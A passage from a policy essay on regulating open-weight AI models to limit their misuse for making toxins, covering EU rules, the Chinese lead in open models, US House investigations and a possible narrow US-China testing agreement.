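The EU's voluntary code of practice helps companies follow these rules. Özcan and colleagues explain that it encourages open developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, because they can do little monitoring afterwards. That is the right emphasis, but the law's threshold is based on the computing used for training rather than the knowledge a model contains. A small model built for chemistry could fall well below it. EU officials can ask a company to withdraw a model, but that would come too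 late once the weights are published.

### When the leading open models are Chinese

A national law mainly affects companies that that country's courts can reach. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* observes that the best open-weight models are Chinese, while leading Western developers tend to keep their best models closed. If the United States banned all American open releases, a poisoner could still download Kimi K3 or a GLM model.

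A US law could still prevent harm if an American company wanted to publish a model ahead of the Chinese ones. In testimony to a House committee, Mahmood (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. A rule that stopped American companies from publishing their strongest models could therefore delay free access to a new ability by about seven months.

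Two Republican House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, have focused on American businesses that use Chinese models. They opened an investigation in April 2026, and the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) listed DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax among the developers that concerned them.

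The House chairmen's report followed on 20 November. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, it found that start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to customise, and they work well. It also warned that removing the models later would take years. The chairmen want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

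These proposals might protect government data or power stations, but they would do almost nothing to stop someone from using a model to make toxins, because people can download open models without a federal contract. More American open models would give businesses an alternative to Chinese ones, but poisoners could use them too, unless American developers filtered out more of the dangerous knowledge.

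Badly designed American rules could increase the use of Chinese models. In an August 2026 letter, senators complained that the administration's unpredictable approach gave buyers more reason to choose Chinese open models (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). Clear rules announced in advance would do less damage than sudden demands to suspend a model.

Governments have some influence over foreign developers. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Chinese developers want Western customers, so a Western government could allow businesses to use only models that have passed a safety test. This would give developers more reason to improve their models than a complete ban would, because under a ban they would gain nothing by meeting the country's standards. But a company that sells nothing in a country can still publish weights there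 for free.

Governments could also order hosting sites to remove the most dangerous models. That might stop an impulsive poisoner, but the order wouldn't cover private copies or every site abroad.

### A narrow agreement with China

The remaining possibility is for China to restrict its own developers. Broad cooperation on AI is unlikely while the two countries compete so hard, but an agreement limited to biological and chemical weapons might be possible. Both belong to the treaties banning these weapons. China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in 2025, lists losing control of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk. Some Z.ai employees have also helped write a proposal for stricter testing before open releases.

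The two governments wouldn't have to share models or trust each other much. They could agree to make their own developers test for a short list of dangerous abilities before publishing weights. Researchers in either country could then check the other's open models by downloading them, which is much easier than inspecting a secret laboratory. They would discover a violation only after publication, but a government that expected to be caught might enforce the rule more carefully.

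American rules would probably have to come before international ones, because Chinese officials would have little reason to accept limits that American developers could ignore. Under a proposal from Harvard's Belfer Center, licensed auditors would enforce biosecurity safeguards in the United States, and treaties and shared technical standards would then extend the system abroad.

The Counterfactual gives a reason to doubt that China would restrict open releases. China censors the internet extensively, yet it lets its companies publish models that anyone can alter to get around that censorship. If the government tolerates this for influence or business, it may also tolerate some risk of poisoning. Özcan and colleagues mention that China might instead restrict open releases to protect its strategic interests. That would reduce the supply of open models without any agreement.

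China also has less reason to cooperate on toxins than on pandemics. An engineered virus released in Chicago could reach Shanghai, but a poisoning there would probably harm nobody in China. Negotiators who want an agreement to cover toxins should therefore include them in the tests from the beginning. The Biological Weapons Convention already treats toxins and contagious agents together, and adding a few toxin tests would take far less work than negotiating a second agreement.
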